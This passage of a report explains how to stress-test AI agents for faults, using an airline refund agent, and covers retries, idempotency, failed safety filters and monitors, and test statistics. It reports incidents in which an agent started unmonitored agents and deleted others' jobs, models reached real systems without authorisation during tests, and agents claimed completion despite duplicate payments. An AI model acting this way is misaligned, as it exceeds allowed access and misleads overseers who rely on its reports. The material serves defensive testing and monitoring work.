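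*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine models deal with this in 25,930 runs. The six strongest models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents used simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work, and Li told them all to perform every action exactly once. A separate record showed which actions had taken effect, so the grading didn't depend on the agents' reports.

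| What happened | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|
| The action took effect and the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the strong models checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of these runs. A better model can therefore handle some faults better, although the experiment with the two gpt-oss models didn't show this.

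The same check fails when the request is still on its way. The agent finds no refund and sends another request, and then the first one arrives. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this, because every check gives the same result for a lost request as for a very late one until the late one takes effect. An agent that eventually retries when a request is lost, as it must to complete the task, will also retry when a request is very late and create a duplicate.

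Waiting before the check works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. Li compared a fixed delay of 90 seconds with delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours. In the next table, a run is correct if every action took effect exactly once.

| Response to the timeout | Correct runs, fixed delay | Correct runs, varying delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% |
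| Wait 1 minute, check, then retry | 43% | 42% |
| Wait 5 minutes, check, then retry | 99% | 67% |
| Wait 1 hour, check, then retry | not tested | 84% |
| The service accepts action identifiers | 91% | 92% |

The method in the last row makes a retry *idempotent*, so that it has the same effect whether the tool receives it once or several times. The agent's software gives the refund an identifier and sends it with every attempt. When the payment tool receives an identifier it has already handled, it returns the earlier result without paying again. Across all the faults Li tested with four of the models, offering identifiers for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. When an agent reused its original identifier after a late request, there were no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without an identifier or made up a new one for the retry.

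Three other results are relevant to the airline:

- Software libraries that automatically retry failed calls lowered the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model could check anything.
- Services that offered no way to check produced fewer duplicates (13%) than services that did (28% to 31%). Without a check, the strong models usually asked a human.
- A protective layer told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry. The model then asked humans less often, and duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

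### Stable identifiers

An identifier has to stay the same for every attempt at one action and differ for every new action. This is harder than it sounds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its content and the current time period:

k = hash(agent, action type, content, time period)

A *hash* turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. If the time period is one hour and the agent sends a refund at 13:59 and retries at 14:01, the two attempts get different identifiers and the customer may be paid twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the identifier from selected fields of the request and by default returns the earlier result to any repeat within 24 hours. This stops a retry from opening a second support ticket, but it would also block a genuine second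 request with the same values in those fields. For example, a passenger who buys two identical €30 baggage vouchers on the same day might receive only one.

A safer method is to create a random identifier when the agent first decides on the action and save it before sending anything. Every retry then uses the saved identifier, while the second voucher gets its own. The airline's software should do this rather than the model, which may change the identifier when it retries.

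### A durable record and a check afterwards

The agent's software can also crash halfway through an action. If the identifier existed only in memory, it is gone, and the restarted software doesn't know that it sent a refund. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system with three protections against this:

- Each action has a stable identifier, and the target service (a test database) refuses to carry out the same one twice.
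- Before sending the action, the software writes it to a *ledger*, a record on disk that survives a crash, and marks it complete afterwards.
- After a crash, the software looks up unfinished actions in the ledger and asks the target whether they took effect.

The full system also checked that each action was authorised before it ran, and kept sealed evidence of what happened. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and changing the state of a case. Xu compared the full system with three simpler ones that had neither the ledger nor protection against repeats. Xu recorded the models' requests once and replayed them in every system, so differences between models' decisions couldn't affect the comparison.

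In 200 trials in which the software crashed after the action took effect or the request arrived again, the full system never repeated an effect. Each simpler system repeated one in 117 trials. The simpler systems didn't fail every time, partly because some actions can't take effect twice. A request to move a case from "open" to "closed" fails harmlessly the second time, because the case is no longer open. In a later experiment with lost or delayed confirmations, the simpler systems repeated every alert and every ticket update but none of these state changes. The airline can use the same protection, for example by having the payment tool reject any refund for a booking that it has already marked as refunded.

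Removing one protection at a time showed what each contributed. Without the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials the software couldn't tell whether the action had taken effect, so a customer who asked about her refund would get no definite answer. Without the ledger and its related functions, none of the 170 effects in one comparison had a completed record in the software, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, down from all 300.

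The result of 100 out of 100 partly follows from the design, because the software marked an unfinished action as uncertain and didn't send it again. Li's analysis suggests that if the target service returns the original result for a repeated identifier, the software can instead resend the request until it gets an answer, which both completes and confirms the action. The check is still necessary when a service doesn't return earlier results, or when the airline no longer wants to send the refund if it hasn't already gone out.

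These protections cut the system's capacity to roughly one-seventh of the simplest system's. It handled 42 actions a second on a Linux machine, compared with 319, and 3 on a Windows machine, compared with 21. Xu didn't measure how much each protection contributed to the slowdown, and the Windows machine was writing to an external USB drive. A typical action on Windows took about 0.09 seconds longer, which no customer would notice. But the lower capacity could matter on a stormy day, so the airline might use the full system for payments and a simpler one for looking up flight times.

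When Xu caused writes of the sealed evidence to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because the software refused to mark an action complete without that evidence. An operator has to decide in advance whether a refund left unresolved in this way should wait for a person.

Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of the two machines, but the trials reused only 24 cases and all ran on one computer, with a database built for the test. The exact failure rates may therefore differ elsewhere, but the same kinds of failure will probably occur because they follow from how the systems work.

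The airline can reproduce all of this with its dummy payment tool. In separate runs for the same €120 refund, a tester drops the request, drops the confirmation, delivers the request two minutes late, delivers it twice, and shuts down the agent's software just after the payment. After each run, she counts the payments in the tool's own record. She can't rely on the agent's final message, because in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. She should also check that the customer received the refund, since an agent that never retries would pass a test that counts only duplicates. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments on agents at least once a month, with written criteria for an acceptable result in each scenario.

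## Failures of safety filters and monitors

A broken safety filter can be harder to notice than a broken payment tool, which stops refunds and leads customers to complain. If the airline's filter breaks, customers may still get their answers, often sooner than usual because the answers aren't checked first. The dashboard shows shorter response times and fewer refusals, which looks like an improvement. A *monitor*, which reviews an agent's conversations or actions and alerts staff to problems, can also fail unnoticed. If it stops working, staff get no alerts, just as they would on a day without problems.

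A failed filter is hard to detect because a working one rarely blocks anything. Anthropic has a monitor that checks the actions of its research and engineering agents before they run. In August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). If blocks occur independently at that rate, a working monitor has a 5% chance of going 141,000 decisions without one. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions that month, or about 141,000 every six minutes. An airline whose agent makes 10,000 decisions a day would have to wait two weeks before the absence of blocks suggested a failure.

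### Fail-open and fail-closed

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and its filter is available 99.9% of the time. The filter would be unavailable for about a million requests a day, which the system would let through unchecked if it fails open or reject if it fails closed, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

A fail-open system can let requests through unchecked even while its safety filter is running. If the software waits half a second for each verdict and one verdict in a thousand takes longer, one request in a thousand goes through unchecked.

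Whether to fail open or closed depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the airline's filter catches a false promise in one of every 500 answers, and each false promise costs €150 on average. An unchecked answer then costs 30 cents on average. If sending a customer to staff costs €3, failing open is cheaper. For answers that trigger a payment, the filter might catch one mistake in 50, at €400 each. An unchecked answer then costs €8 on average, so the airline should fail closed. This arithmetic is little help for harms that are extremely rare and can't be undone, such as helping someone build a weapon. The case for failing closed is much stronger for those harms.

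The airline can therefore set the rule separately for each kind of request. It can also hold an answer for a few seconds and run the filter again, which is enough if the fault is brief. Many systems fail open only because a programmer wrote code that records an error and continues, so the airline should find out what its software does when the filter fails before it relies on any rule.

### Eleven months without a filter

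In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a long filter failure. Since May 2025, the company has used *classifiers*, models that sort text into categories, to stop its main models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

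The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which the contractors' traffic also carried. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no alert reached any reviewer. In 2025, Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate parts of its safeguards plan. On these platforms, this one flag disabled the first two. Access controls were also weak, because outside vendors vetted the contractors and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious applicant.

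Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February, and *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) dates the discovery to April. Neither article explains what led to the discovery. Because the logs were missing, Anthropic had to use the raw transcripts, and it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own teams had written on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately looked for weaknesses. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

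This is reassuring, although it depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having recognised whatever the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to Webull, it fixed the fault and corrected its February report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company also concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

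The same risk report describes two other failures of this kind, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the first, filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several model generations. Staff found out only while investigating a recent model's troubling behaviour. In the second, an employee's agent started other, unmonitored agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed when the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. No alarm alerted staff to either failure, and they discovered both from the consequences.

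### Breaking the filter in a sealed copy

The simplest test is to switch the filter off in an isolated copy of the system. The tester records whether answers still go out, whether anyone gets an alert, and how quickly. To avoid using dangerous material, she can invent a harmless phrase, instruct the filter to block any request that contains it, and see whether such a request gets an answer.

The copy used for testing has to be actually isolated from real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally run without some of their safeguards, and that an outside company's test environment had an unintended internet connection. According to a letter from the office of US Representative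 Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment, and run a monitor that can end the test. It is also building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Next, the tester delays the filter's verdict past its time limit. A late verdict can be useless even if the software acts on it, because many services display an answer while the model is still generating it. If "block" arrives after three seconds, the customer may already have read the false refund promise. The tester should therefore record what appeared on the customer's screen, since the final log may show only that the filter blocked the answer.

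She then returns verdicts that the software can't read. The result depends on how the programmer wrote the rule:

| Filter's reply | Rule: stop the answer if the reply is "block" | Rule: send the answer only if the reply is "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Sent | Sent |
| block | Stopped | Stopped |
| blocked | Sent | Stopped |
| unsure | Sent | Stopped |
| (empty) | Sent | Stopped |

A rule that withholds an answer only when the filter returns "block" fails open, because any reply the rule's author didn't foresee lets the answer through. The rule may work for years, until an update to the filter changes the label to "blocked" and the system sends every answer.

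All these tests also need to include harmless requests, to catch a filter that blocks everything. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) makes a similar point about robots, which can look secure merely because they have stopped, and proposes measuring safety, authorisation and useful work separately. When Anthropic retrained a biology classifier that had been blocking too many harmless questions, it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful ones.

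### Liveness and coverage on the live system

Testing a sealed copy would probably not have revealed the Anthropic gap, because the filter would have worked in a copy with ordinary settings. Two further checks have to run continuously on the real system.

A *liveness test* sends the marked request through the live service at regular intervals and raises an alarm if the service answers. If the filter is missing on one server in a hundred and the airline sends one marked request a minute to a random server, the test has a 95% chance of finding the fault within five hours. But if the airline always sends the request from the same ordinary account, the test will never reach a route that only contractors use. The airline should send a marked request through every route and with every combination of settings that real traffic has.

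The marked phrase should be unmistakable, because the filter's verdict on a borderline request can change with the batch size, as some refusals do. Because the phrase is so easy to detect, this test shows only that the filter runs and that the system acts on its verdicts. To learn whether the filter detects harmful requests, the airline needs a varied set of labelled examples.

A *coverage test* compares the number of requests with the number of verdicts from the filter. The request count must come from a source outside the filter, such as billing records or network equipment. Anthropic's flag disabled the logging along with the blocking, so comparing the filter's own records would not have revealed any missing verdicts.

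Comparing total requests with total verdicts can also miss unchecked requests. Anthropic's contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. In a service with a billion requests a day, that is 0.04% of traffic, too little to trigger an alarm set at 0.1%. Counting the contractors' route separately would have shown about 400,000 requests and no verdicts on the first day. Similarly, if 950 of 1,000 requests get a verdict and retries produce a second verdict for 50 of them, the totals match even though 50 requests went unchecked. Giving each request an identifier and looking for identifiers without a verdict avoids this problem.

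Some monitors check only a sample, so the test has to compare the share they actually check with the intended share. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of one monitor that covers 25% of certain potentially consequential actions by its coding agents. Measured coverage of 24% would be unremarkable, but 3% would mean that something had broken.

### Fallback routes

Fallback routes, such as a switch to a smaller model, are often hastily built or rarely used, and they may lack the safety filter. A filter that is present may still work badly, for example because it expects the main model's output format.

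Some fallbacks are part of a provider's own service. In *11th June 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes an announcement that requests flagged by certain safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8. According to an Anthropic help page, an older model can have different safety measures from its successor. A company that has tested its filter only with the main model therefore doesn't know how well the whole system is protected after a switch to the fallback model.

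The tester should trigger each fallback in turn and send the marked request and a few harmless ones through it. She should also test cached answers, because the cache may have stored unchecked answers while the filter was down.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

A *fail-safe* system goes into a safe state when something breaks, while a *fault-tolerant* system keeps doing its job, usually because it has a spare. A filter that fails closed is fail-safe, and adding a second filter makes the service more fault-tolerant.

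Two filters can still fail together, as copies of a model can. A setting like Anthropic's flag could switch off both at once, so the system needs a rule for when no filter returns a result.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes two systems in the ATLAS detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One controls the detector's equipment in normal use, and a separate safety system can override it and bring the equipment to a safe state. The safety system has redundant parts, so a fault in one doesn't remove the protection. An AI agent's filter could likewise run separately from the agent's software, so that a crash or a wrong setting in one doesn't disable the other.

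Sakharov also argues that safety depends on the transitions between states as well as the states. The airline's agent can safely refuse to begin a rebooking. But if the filter fails after the agent cancels the old flight and before it books the new one, stopping leaves the passenger without a seat. The software should get approval for both steps before it starts, and pass the case to staff if it can't finish. Testers can check this by switching the filter off between the two steps.

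### Emergency actions

In the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, a robot acts only if a safety gate and a separate authorisation gate both accept the action. A hospital delivery robot, for instance, may enter only areas its operator has approved. If the authorisation gate is down, the robot should not enter another room.

A stop command needs its own route that works without the language model, the network or the authorisation check. If it had to pass through the same authorisation gate as other commands, a broken server could leave the robot moving. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot would travel three metres while the software waited two seconds for a decision, and a strict fail-closed rule would then reject the stop command.

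The exception should cover only actions that bring the robot to a safe state, and restarting should require normal authorisation. Engineers also have to decide how each machine should stop. A wheeled robot can brake, but an arm that cuts its power while lifting a heavy object may drop it, so the arm should hold its position.

To test the exception, engineers switch off the authorisation check while the robot is moving in an empty area, press the stop button and measure how far the robot travels. They then try to restart it. The restart should fail until the check works again. They repeat the test with the network disconnected and with the language model frozen in the middle of a reply.

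The airline's own emergency action is to suspend all refunds when the agent starts paying out wrong amounts. If the switch that suspends them is on a web page that requires staff to log in, a fault in the login system could make it unusable when they need it. The airline should turn off the login system in its test copy, let the agent issue dummy refunds, and time how long the staff on duty take to stop them.

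## Choosing the tests and reading the results

The airline's agent has dozens of parts, and each can fail in several ways, with different severity and for different lengths of time. A team can't test every fault, so it has to choose a few, decide how often to repeat each test, and work out how much a clean result proves.

### Three ways to choose a fault

A tester can pick faults at random, take them from records of past incidents, or work backwards from the harm she wants to prevent.

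Choosing faults at random can expose weaknesses nobody thought of. Suppose the system has 40 parts and a tool switches off one of them at random every working day. Over a year of 250 working days, each part has a 99.8% chance of being switched off at least once. But some weaknesses appear only when two particular parts fail together, and 40 parts make 780 pairs. At one pair per working day, testing them all would take at least three years. Much of the time in random testing also goes to faults that do little harm.

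Incident records show which faults happen and how often, so MCP-Injector draws its faults from public bug reports. But incident records leave out faults that haven't happened yet or that nobody noticed. Before Anthropic discovered its eleven-month filter gap, no list of past incidents would have suggested testing the contractors' route.

*Hazard analysis* starts from the harm. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a talk by the engineer Yury Niño at an MIT workshop, combines chaos engineering with the safety method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). A team using this approach first lists the losses it can't accept, then diagrams which parts of the system control which others and what feedback each part gets. For every control action, the team asks whether omitting it, getting it wrong or doing it late would be dangerous. Each dangerous case becomes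 a prediction that the team tests by injecting a fault.

For the airline, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Control action | When it is dangerous | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer the customer to staff | Missing: the customer waits for a person who never comes | Disconnect the staff chat system |
| Pay a refund | Wrong: the customer gets €1.20 instead of €120 | Change the payment tool's currency unit |
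| Block an answer | Late: the customer has already read it | Delay the filter's verdict |

The first row is easy to overlook. Many of the airline's fallbacks end with a transfer to staff, so one fault in the chat system could disable all of those fallbacks.

Niño gives the example of a bank's conversational agent. One experiment delays every call to the bank's systems by five seconds while many customers send requests at once, then checks whether the agent's logs and the bank's systems agree. Niño counts it as a failure if the customer sees a timeout and the bank hasn't made the payment. The bank should also look for payments that went through even though the customer saw a timeout, because the customer may then pay twice.

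Another of Niño's experiments tests whether an agent buys a laptop when a customer remarks, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." Nothing in the system is broken, so neither random shutdowns nor a search for broken parts would find this weakness.

Hazard analysis misses anything left out of the diagram. If the team forgets that contractors reach the model by a separate route, it won't ask what happens when that route has no filter. Hazard analysis also takes more staff time than running a tool that causes random failures. Niño concludes that causing random failures is not enough to anticipate losses, which is plausible, but Google published no counts of the weaknesses each method found. It seems sensible to use hazard analysis for actions that can do serious harm, incident records for common faults, and some random testing for surprises.

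The way a team chooses faults also affects what its failure rate means. If the airline picks the 20 most dangerous faults and the agent mishandles eight, the 40% failure rate applies only to those 20. To estimate the share of faults the agent would mishandle in use, the airline would have to draw faults at random in proportion to how often they occur.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

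p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. One failure in 300 runs raises that upper limit to about 1.6%.

The same formula gives the number of runs that a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once:

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

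Many published tests are much smaller than this. *AgentCheck* used 12 types of fault with ten cases each, and all five agent configurations passed all ten cases for two of the types. But a configuration that passes ten out of ten could still fail 26% of the time. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30% here, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

Injecting faults makes it practical to study rare ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that many faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in live use. Suppose a payment confirmation gets lost in one of every 1,000 refunds. If the airline injects this fault 300 times and sees no wrong payment, at most about 1% of lost confirmations lead to a wrong payment, or about one refund in 100,000. The airline would have to watch about 300,000 ordinary refunds to learn the same thing.

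These limits apply only to failures that the tester can detect. If the grader misses half of the wrong answers, 300 runs with no reported failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Automated graders also raise false alarms, so a person should check the reported failures.

### Paired runs

In a *paired* test, the tester runs each task once with the fault and once without it. Some tasks are much harder than others, and pairing stops those differences from hiding the effect of the fault.

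Suppose the agent completes 70 of 100 tasks normally and 60 of 100 with a slow booking tool. If the two sets contain different tasks, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. Now suppose both sets contain the same tasks, and 12 tasks succeed only normally while 2 succeed only with the slow tool. The totals are still 70 and 60, but if the slow tool made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about one time in 77.

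AgentCheck supports such comparisons by recording an agent's run and applying a chosen fault to it. A fault-free run can also help engineers diagnose a problem. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tested how well language models identify injected faults from an agent's logs. Adding a matching fault-free run for comparison increased the share of cases they recognised where text had exceeded the model's input limit by up to 55 percentage points. Bypassed safety filters were still hard to detect, perhaps because skipping a filter leaves the rest of the run looking normal.

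### Repeated runs of one prompt

A tester could reach 300 runs by sending one refund question 300 times. If the agent never fails, she has good evidence about that question but very little about others. The agent might always handle a cancelled flight correctly but fail whenever the customer has used a voucher.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information repeated runs provide. If the tester runs each prompt m times, for n runs in total, the number of independent runs they are worth is about

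n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results for one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different prompts, and 1 if a prompt always gives the same result. With 20 prompts, 15 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much information as about 38 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 8%, rather than the 1% it would be if all 300 were independent. Using 300 different prompts would be much better. Variations that a model writes from a single template may be too similar to count as different prompts.

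Repeating a task shows how much its result varies. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 218 tasks, each 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with two flipped bits in one randomly chosen weight, for a total of 6,814 runs. Each faulted run had a new random corruption, so the repeats covered different faults as well as chance variation. Even so, 20 runs of one task with no failures leave an upper limit of 14% on its failure rate, so a design like this is better for estimating overall rates than for certifying any single task.

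### Several faults at once

Real faults often occur together. A storm that raises an airline's traffic may also slow the tools that report flight times, and a server is more likely to fail under heavy load. Faults that are harmless alone may cause problems together. For example, the airline can run without one of its four servers on a quiet night, but perhaps not on a busy afternoon.

To see whether two faults make each other worse, the tester compares their combined effect with the effect expected if they were independent. Suppose losing a server lowers goodput by 2% and peak load lowers it by 5%. Together they should leave 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of goodput. If only 60% remains, the faults interact, and the airline should look for a cause such as retries.

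With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and over a million combinations in all. A team can start with faults that share a cause, such as the storm, and then look at protections that depend on each other. For example, the airline's switch to a smaller model is meant to protect customers from an overload, so the airline should test that switch while the safety filter is also overloaded.

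For the rest, *pairwise testing* covers every pair of faults in a small number of tests. Five tests are enough for four faults:

| Test | Peak load | One server lost | Payment tool slow | Document search empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the tests include a case with both faults, a case with neither, and a case with each fault alone. Trying every combination would take 16 tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of faults. Ten faults have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover all the pairs.

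When a test combines several faults, one can hide another. If the document search returns nothing, the agent may transfer the customer to staff before it calls the slow payment tool. The tester should therefore check the logs to confirm that each fault took effect. When a test fails, she can remove the faults one at a time to find out which ones contributed to the failure.

Few agent benchmarks combine different kinds of stress. Gupta, who built one that does, compared six earlier benchmarks and found that one measured consistency over repeated runs and another partly covered fault injection, but none did both.

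### Testing on real customers

The strongest argument for testing an AI system on live traffic is that a test copy may lack the setting that causes the problem, as in Anthropic's filter gap. But a live test can harm people, and testers can estimate how many from the sample size.

Suppose the agent's share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 15% when its document search returns nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the airline needs about 140 customers with the fault and 140 without it. About 21 customers in the first group will get a wrong answer, 14 more than without the fault. A stop condition limits the harm but also shrinks the sample. If the airline stops after ten wrong answers in the group with the fault, the test will typically end after about 67 customers in that group, too few to measure the effect well.

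It may be acceptable for a film service's live test to make 14 people lose their place in a film, but it probably isn't acceptable for an airline's to give 14 people false information about a refund, since the airline could learn the same thing by testing a copy of the system with simulated customers. Live tests are better suited to faults whose worst likely effect is a short delay, and to checks that need the real system, such as sending a marked phrase through every route to see whether the filter blocks it.

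Netflix's viewers didn't individually agree to each experiment. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), a paper on how AI safety should handle rare events, recommends isolated environments and simulation for disruptive tests. If a test can only run live, the paper advises getting users' consent and having a fallback ready. Consent can make the results less realistic, though, because people who know about a test may read the answers more sceptically, and those who agree to take part may be unusually patient.

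The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets conditions for some tests of this kind. These are tests of *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, before they go on the market. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, the safeguards should include informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* also requires the company to send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. A test may last six months and may be extended once for another six.

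These conditions don't cover a company that injects faults into a system already on the market. But a bank testing its live lending model this way could reasonably adopt the same safeguards, especially the ability to reverse a decision.

### Automating the whole cycle

Software has long been able to inject faults and collect measurements, while people decided what to test and repaired what broke. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, which also uses language models to choose the tests and make the repairs. It works on systems that run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many servers.

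ChaosEater reads the system's configuration files and chooses measures of normal behaviour, such as the number of running copies of a service. It writes a short program to check each measure, then picks a plausible event, such as a sales rush, and faults that simulate it. An existing tool injects the faults. The short programs determine whether the system passed, so the result doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the logs. If a check fails, a model looks for the cause and changes the configuration, and ChaosEater repeats the experiment until every check passes.

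The researchers planted one weakness in each of two systems and ran ChaosEater five times on each, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| | Small web server | Online shop with 29 configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weakness | The server never restarts after a crash | The front end has only one copy |
| Average cost | $0.21 | $0.84 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Runs that fixed it | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

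In the remaining run, ChaosEater completed a valid experiment that required no repair, so the planted weakness stayed in place. This is a risk whenever a system chooses its own test. Five successes out of five are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Both weaknesses were simple and had standard remedies (automatic restarts and an extra copy).

Two engineers and three language models reviewed one run for each system and rated every phase at least 3 out of 5. Kikuta and colleagues list three limits. For security reasons, ChaosEater can run only in development environments. It can repair configuration files but not the application's code. It also finds few weaknesses in a single cycle because it doesn't yet use the results of one cycle to plan the next.

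Newer models could probably do this work better, and at these prices the airline could afford to run the system after every change. But a check that counts running servers can't detect a false refund rule, so the airline would have to supply its own measures of answer quality. A person should also review which faults the system chooses.

### Laws and official guidance

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a company may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the company must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later inputs. The article doesn't require fault injection or set a pass mark, but a company that never switches off the main system would find it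 hard to show that its backup works.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for them:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts

A system already in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. A bank's lending model would fall under the first date. An airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

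The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation. It also advises them to show that a system can fail safely, measure how quickly they respond to failures, and have a way to switch the system off. Two less prominent recommendations are particularly useful for stress tests: recording which risks the organisation will not or cannot measure, and involving assessors who didn't build the system.

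NIST's accompanying playbook is more specific. A copy in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6* suggests testing under high load, drift and the conditions of past incidents, and mentions chaos engineering. Another part of the playbook recommends exercises that show whether a system returns to normal after an unexpected event. The framework lets each organisation decide the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate. NIST (2026) described best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage.

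RAND's guide is a short checklist that recommends simulating realistic incidents and checking that core functions keep working when some components fail. It names 11 tools, including Chaos Monkey, but gives no schedule or sample sizes.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the most concrete schedule. It recommends running experiments outside live systems at least monthly and holding a game day every quarter to test staff and alerts as well as software. The written criteria should cover which fallback starts, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take. AWS says an experiment without criteria is just "an interesting demo". It also warns against testing parts only in isolation.

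AWS, which sells a fault-injection service, cites no evidence that a month is the right interval between tests. An airline that changes its agent every week could release four untested versions between monthly tests. AWS also suggests running the tests automatically and blocking any release that fails them, which would solve this problem.

### Growing stronger or passing the drill

Jin and Lee argue that stress should do more than confirm that a system still works. A robust system withstands a shock and a resilient one recovers from it, but an *antifragile* system, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb, gets better because of it. They measure this with a gap:

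Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π_t)

V is how well a way of acting turns out in the real world. The best possible way of acting is π*, and π_t is the one that looks best given the developers' understanding of the world at time t. The system is antifragile if the average gap in V between the two shrinks as developers learn from tests and incidents, and fragile if it grows. Jin and Lee think few systems stay in between, because the world changes and unrepaired weaknesses accumulate.

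They therefore treat the statement "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign. They argue that regular updates may not be enough, because updates made in reaction to failures may come too slowly. They answer the objection that safety calls for caution by recommending small or simulated experiments, with ordinary safeguards still in place.

Jin and Lee conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem behind this claim shows only that they are possible. It proves that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a mistaken view of the world that makes a disastrous plan look best. It is also hard to measure how far a system falls short of the best possible way of acting, since nobody knows what that is. Jin and Lee acknowledge this and suggest using simulations and the best available model of the world instead.

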